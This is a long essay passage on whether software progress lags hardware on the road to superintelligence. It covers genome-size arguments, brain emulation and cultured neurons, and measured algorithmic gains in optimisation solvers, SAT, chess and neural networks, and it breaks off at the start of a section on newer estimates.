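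The environment can supply far more information than the genome. Moravec estimates that the retina makes about ten million detections a second. At one bit each, a single eye would send the brain about 10¹⁶ bits in thirty years, more than a million times the information in the genome. Much of that is repetition, since one moment usually looks like the last, but even a small fraction would exceed the genome's 750 megabytes.

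Kurzweil had allowed for some of this. He claimed only that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment, and he called the calculation an argument from information theory, not a method for reverse-engineering the brain. With that restriction, his point about learning from the environment holds up well. NanoGPT's few hundred lines of code are likewise much smaller than the model they produce, because most of the model's content comes from its training text. Myers's point about cells is harder to answer. A genome does nothing without a cell to interpret it, just as nanoGPT does nothing without a large library of existing software. An engineer with the genome's 750 megabytes but no working account of cell chemistry still could not run the program.

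The genome argument also leaves the timing of premise 2 open, since even a short program can be hard to find.

### Searching among too many programs

A faster computer can test more programs, but each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs. A billion is about 2³⁰, so a billionfold gain in hardware lets an exhaustive search cover programs just 30 bits longer. The compressed genome Kurzweil describes is 400 million bits long. The number of possible programs of that length has about 120 million digits, and no foreseeable computer could try more than a negligible share of them.

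A practical search therefore needs some indication of which way to go. Survival provides one for evolution, but Lanier thought evolution might be slow because it had such a large space to explore. He also pointed out that evolution gets stuck at a local minimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a better design exists. It produced excellent feet, fins and claws but, he said, never a wheel. More than a decade of work on evolving software had produced some impressive isolated results but nothing that improved software in general.

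Kurzweil answered that wheel-like structures do exist at the scale of proteins, and that evolution had produced wheels indirectly by producing people. He also argued that evolution speeds up, because each stage provides better methods for creating the next. The first steps of life took billions of years, but the emergence of *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. This comparison depends heavily on which events count as steps. He partly agreed with Lanier on the practical question. He did not expect a huge evolutionary program to reach human intelligence unaided, and wanted engineers to use the brain as a guide.

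Moravec estimates that evolution needed at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments to produce intelligence. An exhaustive search with that many trials could cover only programs up to about 60 bits long, which gives some idea of how much guidance helps a search. But the estimate may make the search look easier than it is. Intelligent observers can exist only where evolution succeeded, so they would see a success even if most planets with life never produced intelligence.

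Neural networks get far more guidance from each trial. Suppose a network has a billion adjustable numbers. Changing each one separately to see whether the output improves would take about a billion runs. Backpropagation instead works backwards from the error to calculate, for every number at once, whether raising or lowering it would help. This takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs. The training program then changes all the numbers slightly and repeats the process with more data. Local minima have proved much less of an obstacle in large networks than Lanier's argument would suggest, although theorists do not fully understand why.

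So the search argument fails for the numbers inside a network, where more computing power now allows more steps in a useful direction. It still applies to the choice of learning method. Researchers cannot change a design slightly and measure which direction improves it, because many of the choices are all-or-nothing and testing each one properly can take a long training run. Backpropagation also needs an error to measure. Predicting the next word in a text provides one immediately, but a plan that takes ten years to succeed or fail provides very little guidance along the way.

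### Ideas that extra researchers cannot hurry

Shulman and Sandberg gave historical evidence that software lags behind hardware. In Sandberg's account of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Sandberg suggested that AI depends on rare inventions that have to come in sequence. He wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand people working on the same thing for ten years.

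Adding researchers speeds up a project less than proportionally when some of the work cannot start until earlier work has finished. People have to design an experiment, run it and see the result before they know what to try next. Suppose a project involves five years of such steps, plus 5,000 person-years of work that people can divide freely. A thousand researchers would finish in 5 + 5 = 10 years. Ten thousand would need 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 years, so ten times the staff would make the project less than twice as fast. Large groups also duplicate one another's work. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an analysis from the research group Forethought, includes this duplication as the "stepping on toes effect", in which each extra researcher working in parallel adds less than the one before.

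In a postscript about Kurzweil, Lanier had similarly denied that fundamental intellectual achievement was inexorably speeding up.

Sandberg's historical comparison is weaker than his explanation of it. Machine intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what an "equally radical" improvement would have been. If ability rises by a fixed amount each time computing power doubles, a billionfold gain produces only thirty of these increases, and the result could look modest even if hardware were the only cause of progress. AI researchers also did not get most of the billionfold gain. Moravec reported that the computing power available to individual AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second from the 1960s until around 1990, because laboratories moved to cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The first two decades of Sandberg's period therefore provide little evidence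 of what better hardware could do.

Sandberg expected "slow, intermittent and possibly unpredictable progress" if software was the bottleneck. AI has improved much faster and more steadily than that since about 2012, when neural networks began to win major image-recognition contests. Machine learning helps explain why. With hand-written software, vision, translation and programming might each have required a separate series of inventions. A learning method that works for all of them requires far fewer, and once it exists, developers can improve many abilities together by adding data and compute. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" uses this pattern to argue for the importance of hardware.

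The inventions behind those methods have still been rare. Backpropagation became widely known among AI researchers in 1986, the LSTM followed in 1997 and the transformer in 2017. Faster machines may have helped people find these methods or recognise their value, but there is no obvious way to calculate how much sooner ten times as many researchers would have found the transformer. If superintelligence needs another idea of that importance, forecasters cannot use the price of chips or the number of researchers to predict when someone will find it.

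## Brain emulation and computing with living neurons

If nobody can speed up the discovery of the ideas needed to design a mind, engineers might follow Cannon's suggestion and copy a brain without understanding it. A faithful copy would contain the original's learning rules and everything it had learned. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg treated this route as depending mainly on hardware and suggested it as a way around the missing inventions in AI. Bioware is another possible route. Living neurons connect to one another and change with experience without a programmer, so perhaps a large enough mass of them would need no software.

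### What a copy requires

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

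Making an emulation involves roughly five steps:

1. **Scan.** Researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
2. **Reconstruct the wiring.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.
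3. **Infer behaviour.** Researchers work out how each neuron responds to its inputs, how strongly each synapse acts and how experience changes it.
4. **Simulate.** A computer runs the model, ideally connected to a simulated body.
5. **Validate.** Researchers compare the model with the living animal, including in situations they did not use to build it.

Scanning brains and tracing their neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete connectome, a worm's, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. Mapping large brains is still far off. In the biggest human sample, a cubic millimetre of cortex, people had fully corrected the tracings of only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes. But these are problems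 of cost and labour, which better tracing software keeps reducing.

Inferring how the cells behave is a separate problem, because electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons but very little of the chemistry that determines how easily a neuron fires or how strongly a synapse acts. Recordings from living animals could supply some of this, but as of the 2025 report, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The usual method films the calcium that enters active neurons, but at one to thirty frames a second, it is too slow to catch many individual signals.

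### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after fifteen years of work, much of it tracing neurons by hand. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. An ordinary home computer is powerful enough to simulate the worm, yet researchers have not finished emulating it, so hardware is probably not the main obstacle to emulation.

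Researchers have built partial models of the worm C. elegans. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, simulates the worm's neurons and body and can produce basic crawling. Its neurons drive the body but receive no signals back, and the model cannot learn or follow a chemical gradient. BAAIWorm, from 2024, sends signals in both directions. It contains 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it moves along a chemical gradient in a realistic zigzag. But the researchers had electrical measurements for only five representative neurons. They estimated the others by grouping similar cells, and chose connection strengths by searching for values that reproduced recorded activity. Other values might fit the same recordings but produce different behavior in a new situation.

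A third approach is to train an artificial neural network to predict the worm's brain activity without modeling the underlying biology. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting about two minutes ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The wiring diagram leaves out much of what the worm's neurons do. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides, which can act on cells that the releasing neuron does not touch. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and none of the simulations in the 2025 report includes them. It is also unclear how exact a simulation's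 wiring has to be, since up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

The worm is good evidence that hardware and a wiring diagram are not enough. It is weaker evidence about how long it would take to find the missing knowledge, because very few people have looked for it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. That is a lot of work for one laboratory, but it would cost very little compared with what AI companies spend on a single model.

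### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Correcting the automatic tracing took 33 person-years. A connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in 2025.

Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model with surprisingly few assumptions. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in it multiplied by a constant that is the same for the whole brain. The team set this constant using a known feeding circuit, so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons drove a motor neuron for the fly's feeding tube to about 80% of its maximum. They then used the model to predict which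 neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and tested the predictions by switching neurons on or off in living flies. The results were encouraging, and they are a point in favour of emulation because the wiring and one adjustable number were enough to make useful predictions about two behaviours.

The model still leaves out most of what a fly does. It has no body, no gap junctions and none of the slower chemical effects that change a fly's state, and its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them. Its connections also stay fixed, so it cannot learn, whereas a male fly remembers being rejected by a female and courts less afterwards. Learning is the most important omission for anyone hoping to get intelligence by copying a brain. A connectome records the connections at the moment of death, after learning has changed them, but not the rules that changed them.

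Computation can replace some of the missing measurements. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of part of the fly's visual system. They did not know the strength or timing of most connections, so they estimated these values by training the network to detect motion in film clips. Its motion-sensing cells developed response preferences that biologists had already measured in real flies. The method worked because the team knew what the circuit was for and could score its output, but nobody could write a comparable scoring rule for a whole human brain.

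For larger animals, hardware does become a constraint, and memory again runs short before speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain would require about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which one leading AI chip can manage. The model would also need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what that chip holds. Research groups have already used large clusters to run simulations of simplified neurons that approach the size of a human brain. Without data on how real neurons connect and behave, such simulations show only that the computers can handle the load.

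Forecasts of brain emulation have been too optimistic before. Bostrom noted in 2005 that Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM, aimed to build an accurate replica of a 10,000-neuron column of cortex within two to three years. The project's main reconstruction, a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons, appeared in 2015. It reproduced patterns of electrical activity seen in rat tissue, but its builders had to infer most of the wiring from statistical rules.

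### Teaching neurons in a dish

With living tissue, real neurons do the computing, so nobody has to work out how a neuron behaves. Researchers grow the neurons on a chip covered with tiny electrodes that stimulate the cells and detect their signals. The difficulty is getting the cells to perform a specific task.

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known attempt, DishBrain, which connected cultures of neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Each culture had either about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos or about a million cells grown from human stem cells. Pulses from eight electrodes encoded the ball's position, with the choice of electrode indicating its height and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, indicating its distance. A computer counted the signals from other regions of the chip and moved the paddle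 up or down depending on which regions were more active.

Neurons in a dish can't be rewarded with points or praise, so the team used predictability as feedback. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same brief burst. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times. The idea came from neuroscientist and co-author Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living systems act to keep their sensations predictable. On this theory, the neurons should change their activity to avoid the random pulses.

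The team compared the first five minutes of each twenty-minute session with the last fifteen. It used three main controls: chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the game, and paddles that moved at random. Only the cultures that played with feedback improved, and in the last fifteen minutes their average rallies were longer than those of every control group. In a second experiment, cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback did not improve.

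By these tests, the effect was real but fairly small. The paper gives t values of 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells. If these compare the two parts of the same sessions, the average improvement was about 0.6 of a standard deviation for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells. The sessions came from only nine mouse and eleven human cultures, so they were not independent. The human cultures started out worse than chips with no cells, and even in the later period they did not have significantly more rallies of over three hits than those chips. The cultures also seemed to start again in each session, with no clear sign of learning from one day to the next.

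Most of the criticism concerned the paper's language. Kagan and colleagues called the cultures sentient, by which they meant responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. A bacterium that adjusts to chemicals around it might meet that definition. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a reply with thirty signatories, described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre (2022) was more favourable about the experiment but described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

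*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared the neuron cultures with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. A culture played about 70 rallies in twenty minutes. Each algorithm also played 70, and the cultures' rallies were longer on average. This suggests that living neurons can learn something useful from very little experience. But 70 rallies is very little practice for such algorithms, which can play thousands of games in the time a culture takes to play one session. Several of the paper's authors work for Cortical Labs, which developed DishBrain.

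### What stands in for a program

The DishBrain researchers programmed the experiment for Pong, though not the cells themselves. They decided what the pulses meant, which cells would move the paddle and what would happen after a hit or a miss. They arrived at a working design through three pilot studies, each of which gave the cultures more information about the ball. A different task would need a new set of choices, and the Pong result does not show how to make them for translation or algebra.

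Backpropagation can train artificial neural networks to reduce almost any measurable error. Experimenters have no equivalent for living tissue. DishBrain had about a thousand recording channels for up to a million cells, and no way to read or set the strength of each synapse. The team could only choose the stimulation and rely on the cells to change in a useful direction. If a culture does learn something, nobody can copy what it learned into another dish, and that learning is lost when the cells die.

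Organoids, small balls of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, have a more natural three-dimensional structure than flat cultures. In 2023 Feng Guo's group at Indiana University used one to help recognise speech. The group converted recordings of eight people saying Japanese vowels into electrical pulses, and an ordinary program learned to identify the speaker from the organoid's responses. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training. This approach, known as reservoir computing, avoids training each connection in the tissue. The organoid transforms the signal in a complicated way, but conventional software must still learn to interpret the result.

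Companies now sell access to such tissue. In 2025 Cortical Labs launched the CL1, a machine costing about $35,000 that keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out organoids that researchers can stimulate over the internet. These products make experiments much easier, and more experiments may lead to better training methods. But the products provide life support, electrodes and a programming interface, and customers still have to find out how to teach the cells.

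Kagan and colleagues suggested that general intelligence in living tissue might arrive before general AI because biology is so efficient. Efficiency would help to run such a mind, but researchers would still need to know how to organise one. Growing more neurons may not help much. Bostrom acknowledged that whales and dolphins have bigger cortices than people but lack human-level language and abstract thought. He guessed that the difference might be simple, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. Even so, researchers would have to identify that difference before they could build it into cultured neurons.

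### Starting from a whole brain

The case for biology is much stronger when it starts from a complete brain instead of loose cells, because a human brain already has the structure that DishBrain lacked. Bostrom also thought the brain might use only two or three learning rules, in which case engineers could discover them and build them into an AI without copying any particular brain. In 1998 he made what he called a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough to do this by about 2012, but they did not. AI began advancing rapidly around then with backpropagation, which he had described as biologically unrealistic and poor at scaling to large networks.

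Improving a living brain avoids the copying problem. Genetic selection could raise intelligence without a theory of how it works, much as breeders improved crops before anyone knew about DNA. But selection works with existing variation. Going far beyond the most intelligent people would probably require new genetic changes, and researchers would need to know which ones help. They would also have to wait years for each altered brain to mature before testing it properly.

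Sandberg thought emulation was promising, but he warned in *Why early singularities are softer* that researchers might get stuck on the neuroscience, leaving them with "the same software limitation" as AI. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so many copies of an emulation could run at once by the time someone succeeded. The worm supports his warning, because computers have been powerful enough to emulate it for decades, but researchers still don't know enough about how its neurons work.

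The two bottlenecks differ somewhat, though. An AI researcher may need an idea that nobody knows how to look for, whereas much of the missing neuroscience consists of measurements. Ten laboratories can measure ten times as many neurons as one, so money and staff should speed up this work more reliably than they would speed up an invention like the transformer. It is harder to find out which measurements matter. If a faithful copy needs only synapses and a few cell types, the remaining work is probably large but fairly predictable, judging by the fly models. If it also needs neuropeptides, changing connections and the state of individual molecules, nobody can yet say how much work is left.

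Sandberg thought that work on emulation might produce the insights that AI was missing. Similarly, *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's later book, notes that attempts at emulation may lead to brain-inspired AI instead. A finished emulation would start out only as capable as the person it copied. Bostrom argued that running it on a faster computer would make it "weakly superintelligent", with the same abilities at a higher speed. Making it think better than the best humans, and not just faster, would require improving its design, which takes some of the understanding that copying was supposed to make unnecessary.

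## Software and hardware gains in chess, optimisation and other classical problems

If software generally lags behind hardware, the lag should show up in the older parts of computer science, where people have worked on the same problems for decades and many old programs still run. Researchers have measured progress in chess, logic, factory planning and more than a hundred textbook problems.

### Splitting a speed-up in two

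Suppose an old program on an old computer takes 1,000 minutes to solve a problem, and a new program on a new computer takes one minute. To find out how much of that gain comes from software, run the old program on the new computer too. If it takes 50 minutes, the new machine made the old program 20 times faster, and the new program is another 50 times faster on the same machine:

total speed-up = hardware factor × software factor

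1,000 = 20 × 50

One could also start by running the new program on the old computer. If it takes 20 minutes there, the two factors are the same as before. But the new program may run more slowly there because it relies on memory or processors that the old computer lacks. If it takes 200 minutes, the software factor is 5 and the hardware factor is 200. Both calculations are correct, so the split depends on which machine one uses to compare the programs.

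*cuPDLPx* (2025) attributes the performance of a recent program for solving optimisation problems to improvements in the algorithm and code that exploit graphics processors. Much of that software gain would probably disappear on a computer without a graphics processor.

### The problem that took 82 years

Linear programming finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. For example, a factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make from limited supplies of steel and labour. The most famous speed-up in this field comes from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin, and appeared in a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Grötschel said that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with that year's computers and algorithms. In 2003 it took about a minute. There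 are about 43 million minutes in 82 years, and he divided the gain like this:

43 million = 1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better algorithms)

Over fifteen years, that is a factor of about 1.6 a year for hardware and 2 a year for algorithms. The 82-year figure for 1988 must be an estimate, since nobody ran the calculation for that long.

The council concluded that in many areas, gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" gains from processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that the council's evidence came only from linear programming, which may not be typical. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought Grötschel's problem had very likely been chosen for its large speed-up. An answer in the online discussion *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* pointed out that the council had called it "just one example".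 People often quote the numbers without that phrase, however. They are also more likely to cite a problem that went from hopeless to easy than one that stayed hard.

### Averages over many problems

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared old and new solvers on many problems. They covered linear programming and its mixed-integer form, in which some quantities must be whole numbers because, for instance, an airline cannot fly half a plane. According to ZIB, the Berlin institute where some of the team worked, their baseline was a "virtual best" solver for 2001, which takes the best result from that year's programs on each problem. Koch and colleagues found these average speed-ups:

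| Problem type | Hardware | Algorithms | Total | Algorithms' share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 times | 9 times | 180 times | 42% |
| Mixed-integer | 20 times | 50 times | 1,000 times | 57% |

Over nineteen years, algorithms for linear problems improved by about 12% a year and algorithms for mixed-integer problems by about 23%, while hardware improved by about 17%. Grötschel's example implies that algorithms improved by about 100% a year.

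These averages probably understate the progress in algorithms. Koch warned that results varied enormously and that new programs solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. A speedup cannot be calculated if the old program never finishes, so the largest improvements are the hardest to include in an average.

Other studies of mixed-integer problems give much higher rates. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) includes a comparison of successive commercial solvers on 1,892 such problems, run on the same hardware. The solvers' speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, making them nearly 700,000 times faster. The test stopped any program that ran too long, which made the early solvers look faster than they were. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives a similar software gain of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015. It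 multiplies this by a hardware gain of 570,000 times to get a combined speed-up of about 450 billion times.

That hardware figure implies growth of about 1.8 times a year, which is close to the growth of the world's fastest supercomputers but far above the 17% a year that Koch and colleagues measured. The software figures also disagree, since a 50-fold gain in nineteen years means doubling only about every three and a half years. Progress may have slowed after the 1990s. The baseline probably matters too, because the best 2001 program is harder to beat than an early version of one company's product.

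### New programs on old computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new programs on both old and new machines. The programs solve the satisfiability problem (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with many true-or-false variables can be made true by some combination of their values. Engineers use such programs for tasks such as checking chip designs.

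The team chose three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran them all on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III and a 2019 computer with an Intel Xeon. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved by each group of three solvers and, in brackets, the number solved by at least one of the three.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
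|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 (87) | 80 (124) |
| New solvers | 94 (124) | 191 (198) |

On average, twenty years of software progress led to slightly more solved problems than twenty years of hardware progress, 94 against 80. The two tied at 124 on the bracketed measure. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

The new solvers also gained much more from the new machine, which let them solve 97 more problems on average, compared with 27 more for the old solvers. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, did worst of the new programs on the 1999 computer. The team suspected that the solver's developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

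The choice of old programs also affects the result. All three old solvers already used an important idea from the late 1990s, which was to find the cause of each contradiction the program reaches and add a rule to avoid repeating the mistake. Two slightly older designs, satz and SATO, solved only 9 and 19 problems even on the 2019 computer. If Fichte and colleagues had used those as their baseline, the comparison would have clearly favoured software. But they also left out solvers that split the work among many processors, which removed one of the main advantages of modern hardware.

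Chess gives a similar result. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 blog post, tested a later program, Stockfish 8, with much less computing power. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. On modern hardware, Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,400. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that it would still reach about 3,000 with the power of a 1997 desktop computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that it would match Deep Blue on an ordinary 486 processor from 1994.

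If that is right, home computers were fast enough for world-champion chess at least three years before Deep Blue's win and lacked only a better program. This is one of the few cases where the timing version of the software-bottleneck claim has been checked after the fact. IBM instead made up for weaker software with about a hundred times more computing power. The test was a little generous to the old machine, because it gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which *Measuring hardware overhang* admits was almost unheard of on a 486 at the time.

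### Six domains

Grace collected results from six areas of computer science and estimated that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

| Domain | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3,015 problems from competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011 | 5–15% better each year |
| Chess and Go | Ratings over about four decades for chess and three for Go | Chess up about 50 Elo points a year, Go about one handicap stone; hardware gave roughly half |
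| Factoring large numbers | Records since the 1970s | About 5.5 more digits a year; hardware's share unclear |
| Physics simulations | Published examples of fast progress | Hardware gave roughly half |
| Optimisation | 1,852 practical mixed-integer problems, solver versions from 1991 to 2007 | Speed roughly doubled each year |
| Machine learning | Accuracy in speech, language and vision | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy |

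Grace trusted competitions more than examples picked afterwards, because nobody could choose the competition problems to make progress look good. The SAT competitions meet that standard best, and they show some of the slowest progress in her survey. Doubling a computer's speed every two years cuts solving time by about 29% a year, at least twice the rate at which most of these solvers improved. Progress was faster on harder problems. Among the practical and handcrafted problems, solving times fell by 9% a year for those that had taken less than a second, and by 24% a year for those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

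Her finding about machine learning was soon out of date. AI Impacts noted that the field had made much more progress by 2017. The trend of shrinking gains had ended soon after people described it, so a plateau in software may be a poor guide to the next decade.

### A survey of algorithm families

Sherry and Thompson wanted a sample that did not depend on which success stories people remembered, so they went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They found 113 "families" of algorithms, each containing methods for the same problem. They then worked out how the number of steps each algorithm takes grows with problem size, and compared each family's improvement with a standard measure of processor speed.

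One of their examples is the maximum-subarray problem, which is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest total in a list of gains and losses. The first method, from 1977, took roughly n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982, a new method took only about n steps, making it about a million times faster for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillion times faster for a list of a million. No improvements of this kind have been made since, and there is little room for any, because a program has to read each number at least once.

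Nearly half the families had improved very little or not at all. About 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a better method replaced one whose work grew exponentially. The comparison with hardware depended heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
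| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved more than hardware only when the problem size reached about a trillion. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews algorithmic gains across computer science and describes them as "on par with" hardware gains. That description fits the solvers and chess programs, but most textbook algorithms improved more slowly than hardware at all three sizes.

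A family may stop improving because its best algorithm is already as fast as possible. The survey also counted only exact methods with guaranteed answers. Most AI methods give approximate answers, so Sherry and Thompson's percentages do not apply to them directly.

### Why the rates might be similar

In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Hanson put the rates of improvement in hardware and algorithms within a factor of two of each other. He found this odd because huge companies make faster chips through coordinated research, while algorithms come mostly from many small groups that copy one another. He suspected a common cause. One possibility is that faster hardware helps researchers find better algorithms, for instance by letting them test more ideas.

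Chess offers some support for this. Robert Houdart, who wrote the leading chess program of 2013, told an interviewer that fans had donated hardware for testing it. The optimisation figures also fit, since both hardware and algorithms improved much faster in Grötschel's example than in the later study by Koch and colleagues. But Grötschel's example is a single hand-picked problem, which makes it a weak baseline, and the similarity may partly be due to which problems people study. Sherry and Thompson found no common rate of improvement across the algorithm families they examined.

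### Known goals and first solutions

On the whole, this record counts against the idea that software always falls behind. Lanier expected programmers to waste the gains from faster chips, but in optimisation, logic and chess they added gains of their own that were often about as large.

However, these problems were unusually well suited to steady improvement. Everyone agreed on the goal, and a computer could check whether a new program was faster or won more games. Researchers also had a working program to start from. George Dantzig had a method for linear programming in the 1940s, and the first algorithm for a textbook problem was often a brute-force search that gave the right answer very slowly. Researchers trying to build general intelligence had no agreed test of success and no slow program that already worked. A speed-up is measured between two programs that solve the same problem, so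 it doesn't include the time it took to develop the first one.

Even with a clear goal and a working program, a particular breakthrough can take a long time. Sherry and Thompson calculated that, between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm needing about n³ steps had an average chance of 1.55% per year of being replaced by one needing about n². If that chance stayed constant, the average wait would be about 65 years, although the figure includes some problems for which no faster method may exist.

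## Software and hardware gains in neural networks

A linear-programming solver either finishes a problem or doesn't, so progress shows up as shorter running times. A neural network keeps improving as it trains, and larger networks trained on more data usually do better. To measure software progress, researchers therefore fix a level of performance and compare how much compute different methods need to reach it.

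### Compute-equivalent gain

If an older training method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain score and a newer one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, because the older one needs five times as much compute to reach the same score.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, defines the gain as a function of compute, because it may change with scale. If the old method with C FLOP and the new method with C/f(C) FLOP perform equally well, f(C) is the gain at that scale. A "method" here includes the architecture, the training procedure and the choice of model size and dataset size. Earlier studies mostly assumed that f was constant.

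Comparing two methods directly takes only a few training runs. To estimate a yearly rate for the whole field, researchers usually collect many published models, note each one's compute, date and score, and fit a formula of roughly this kind:

score = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the software, which rises over time. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 2 points, while models with equal compute improve by 3 points a year. A year of better software is then worth 1.5 doublings of compute, a factor of about 2.8. If a doubling instead adds 3 points, the same yearly improvement is worth only one doubling, a factor of 2. Any error in k therefore changes the estimate of software progress, and k is hard to measure because compute and software have improved together.

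### Early estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made one of the first measurements, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They trained later designs until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an improvement by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Computing power that doubled every two years would have grown 11-fold over the same period.

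In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a formula to many image classifiers instead. They found that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Their 95% interval is 4 to 25 months, or a yearly factor of 1.4 to 8. The choice of target may explain part of the difference from Hernandez and Brown. AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach by 2019, and some later methods may help more with harder targets.

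*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, became the standard estimate for language. It compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 12 / 8.4 = 1.43 halvings a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year. Over ten years this compounds to about 20,000, close to the 22,000 that people usually quote from the study.

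The algorithmic gain of 2.7 times a year is well above the growth in computing power per dollar (1.3 to 1.5 times a year) and close to the growth in spending on AI hardware (2.5 times). But training compute grows with both. It rose by about seven orders of magnitude over the period, while algorithmic efficiency rose by 4.3 (a factor of 22,000). On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for 4.3 / (4.3 + 7), or 38%, of the growth in effective compute.

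Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, treat the sources of growth as separate factors:

growth in effective compute = algorithms × hardware × spending

A leading AI company's effective compute grows about 10-fold a year, based on the figures above for algorithms (2.7) and spending (2.5), multiplied by 1.5 for hardware. A developer whose budget stays the same still gets 2.7 × 1.5, or about 4-fold growth. This second estimate is right only if better algorithms help small and large developers equally, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt.

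### Newer estimates

Estimates published since 2025 disagree much more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a published range of 3 to 60 times a year.

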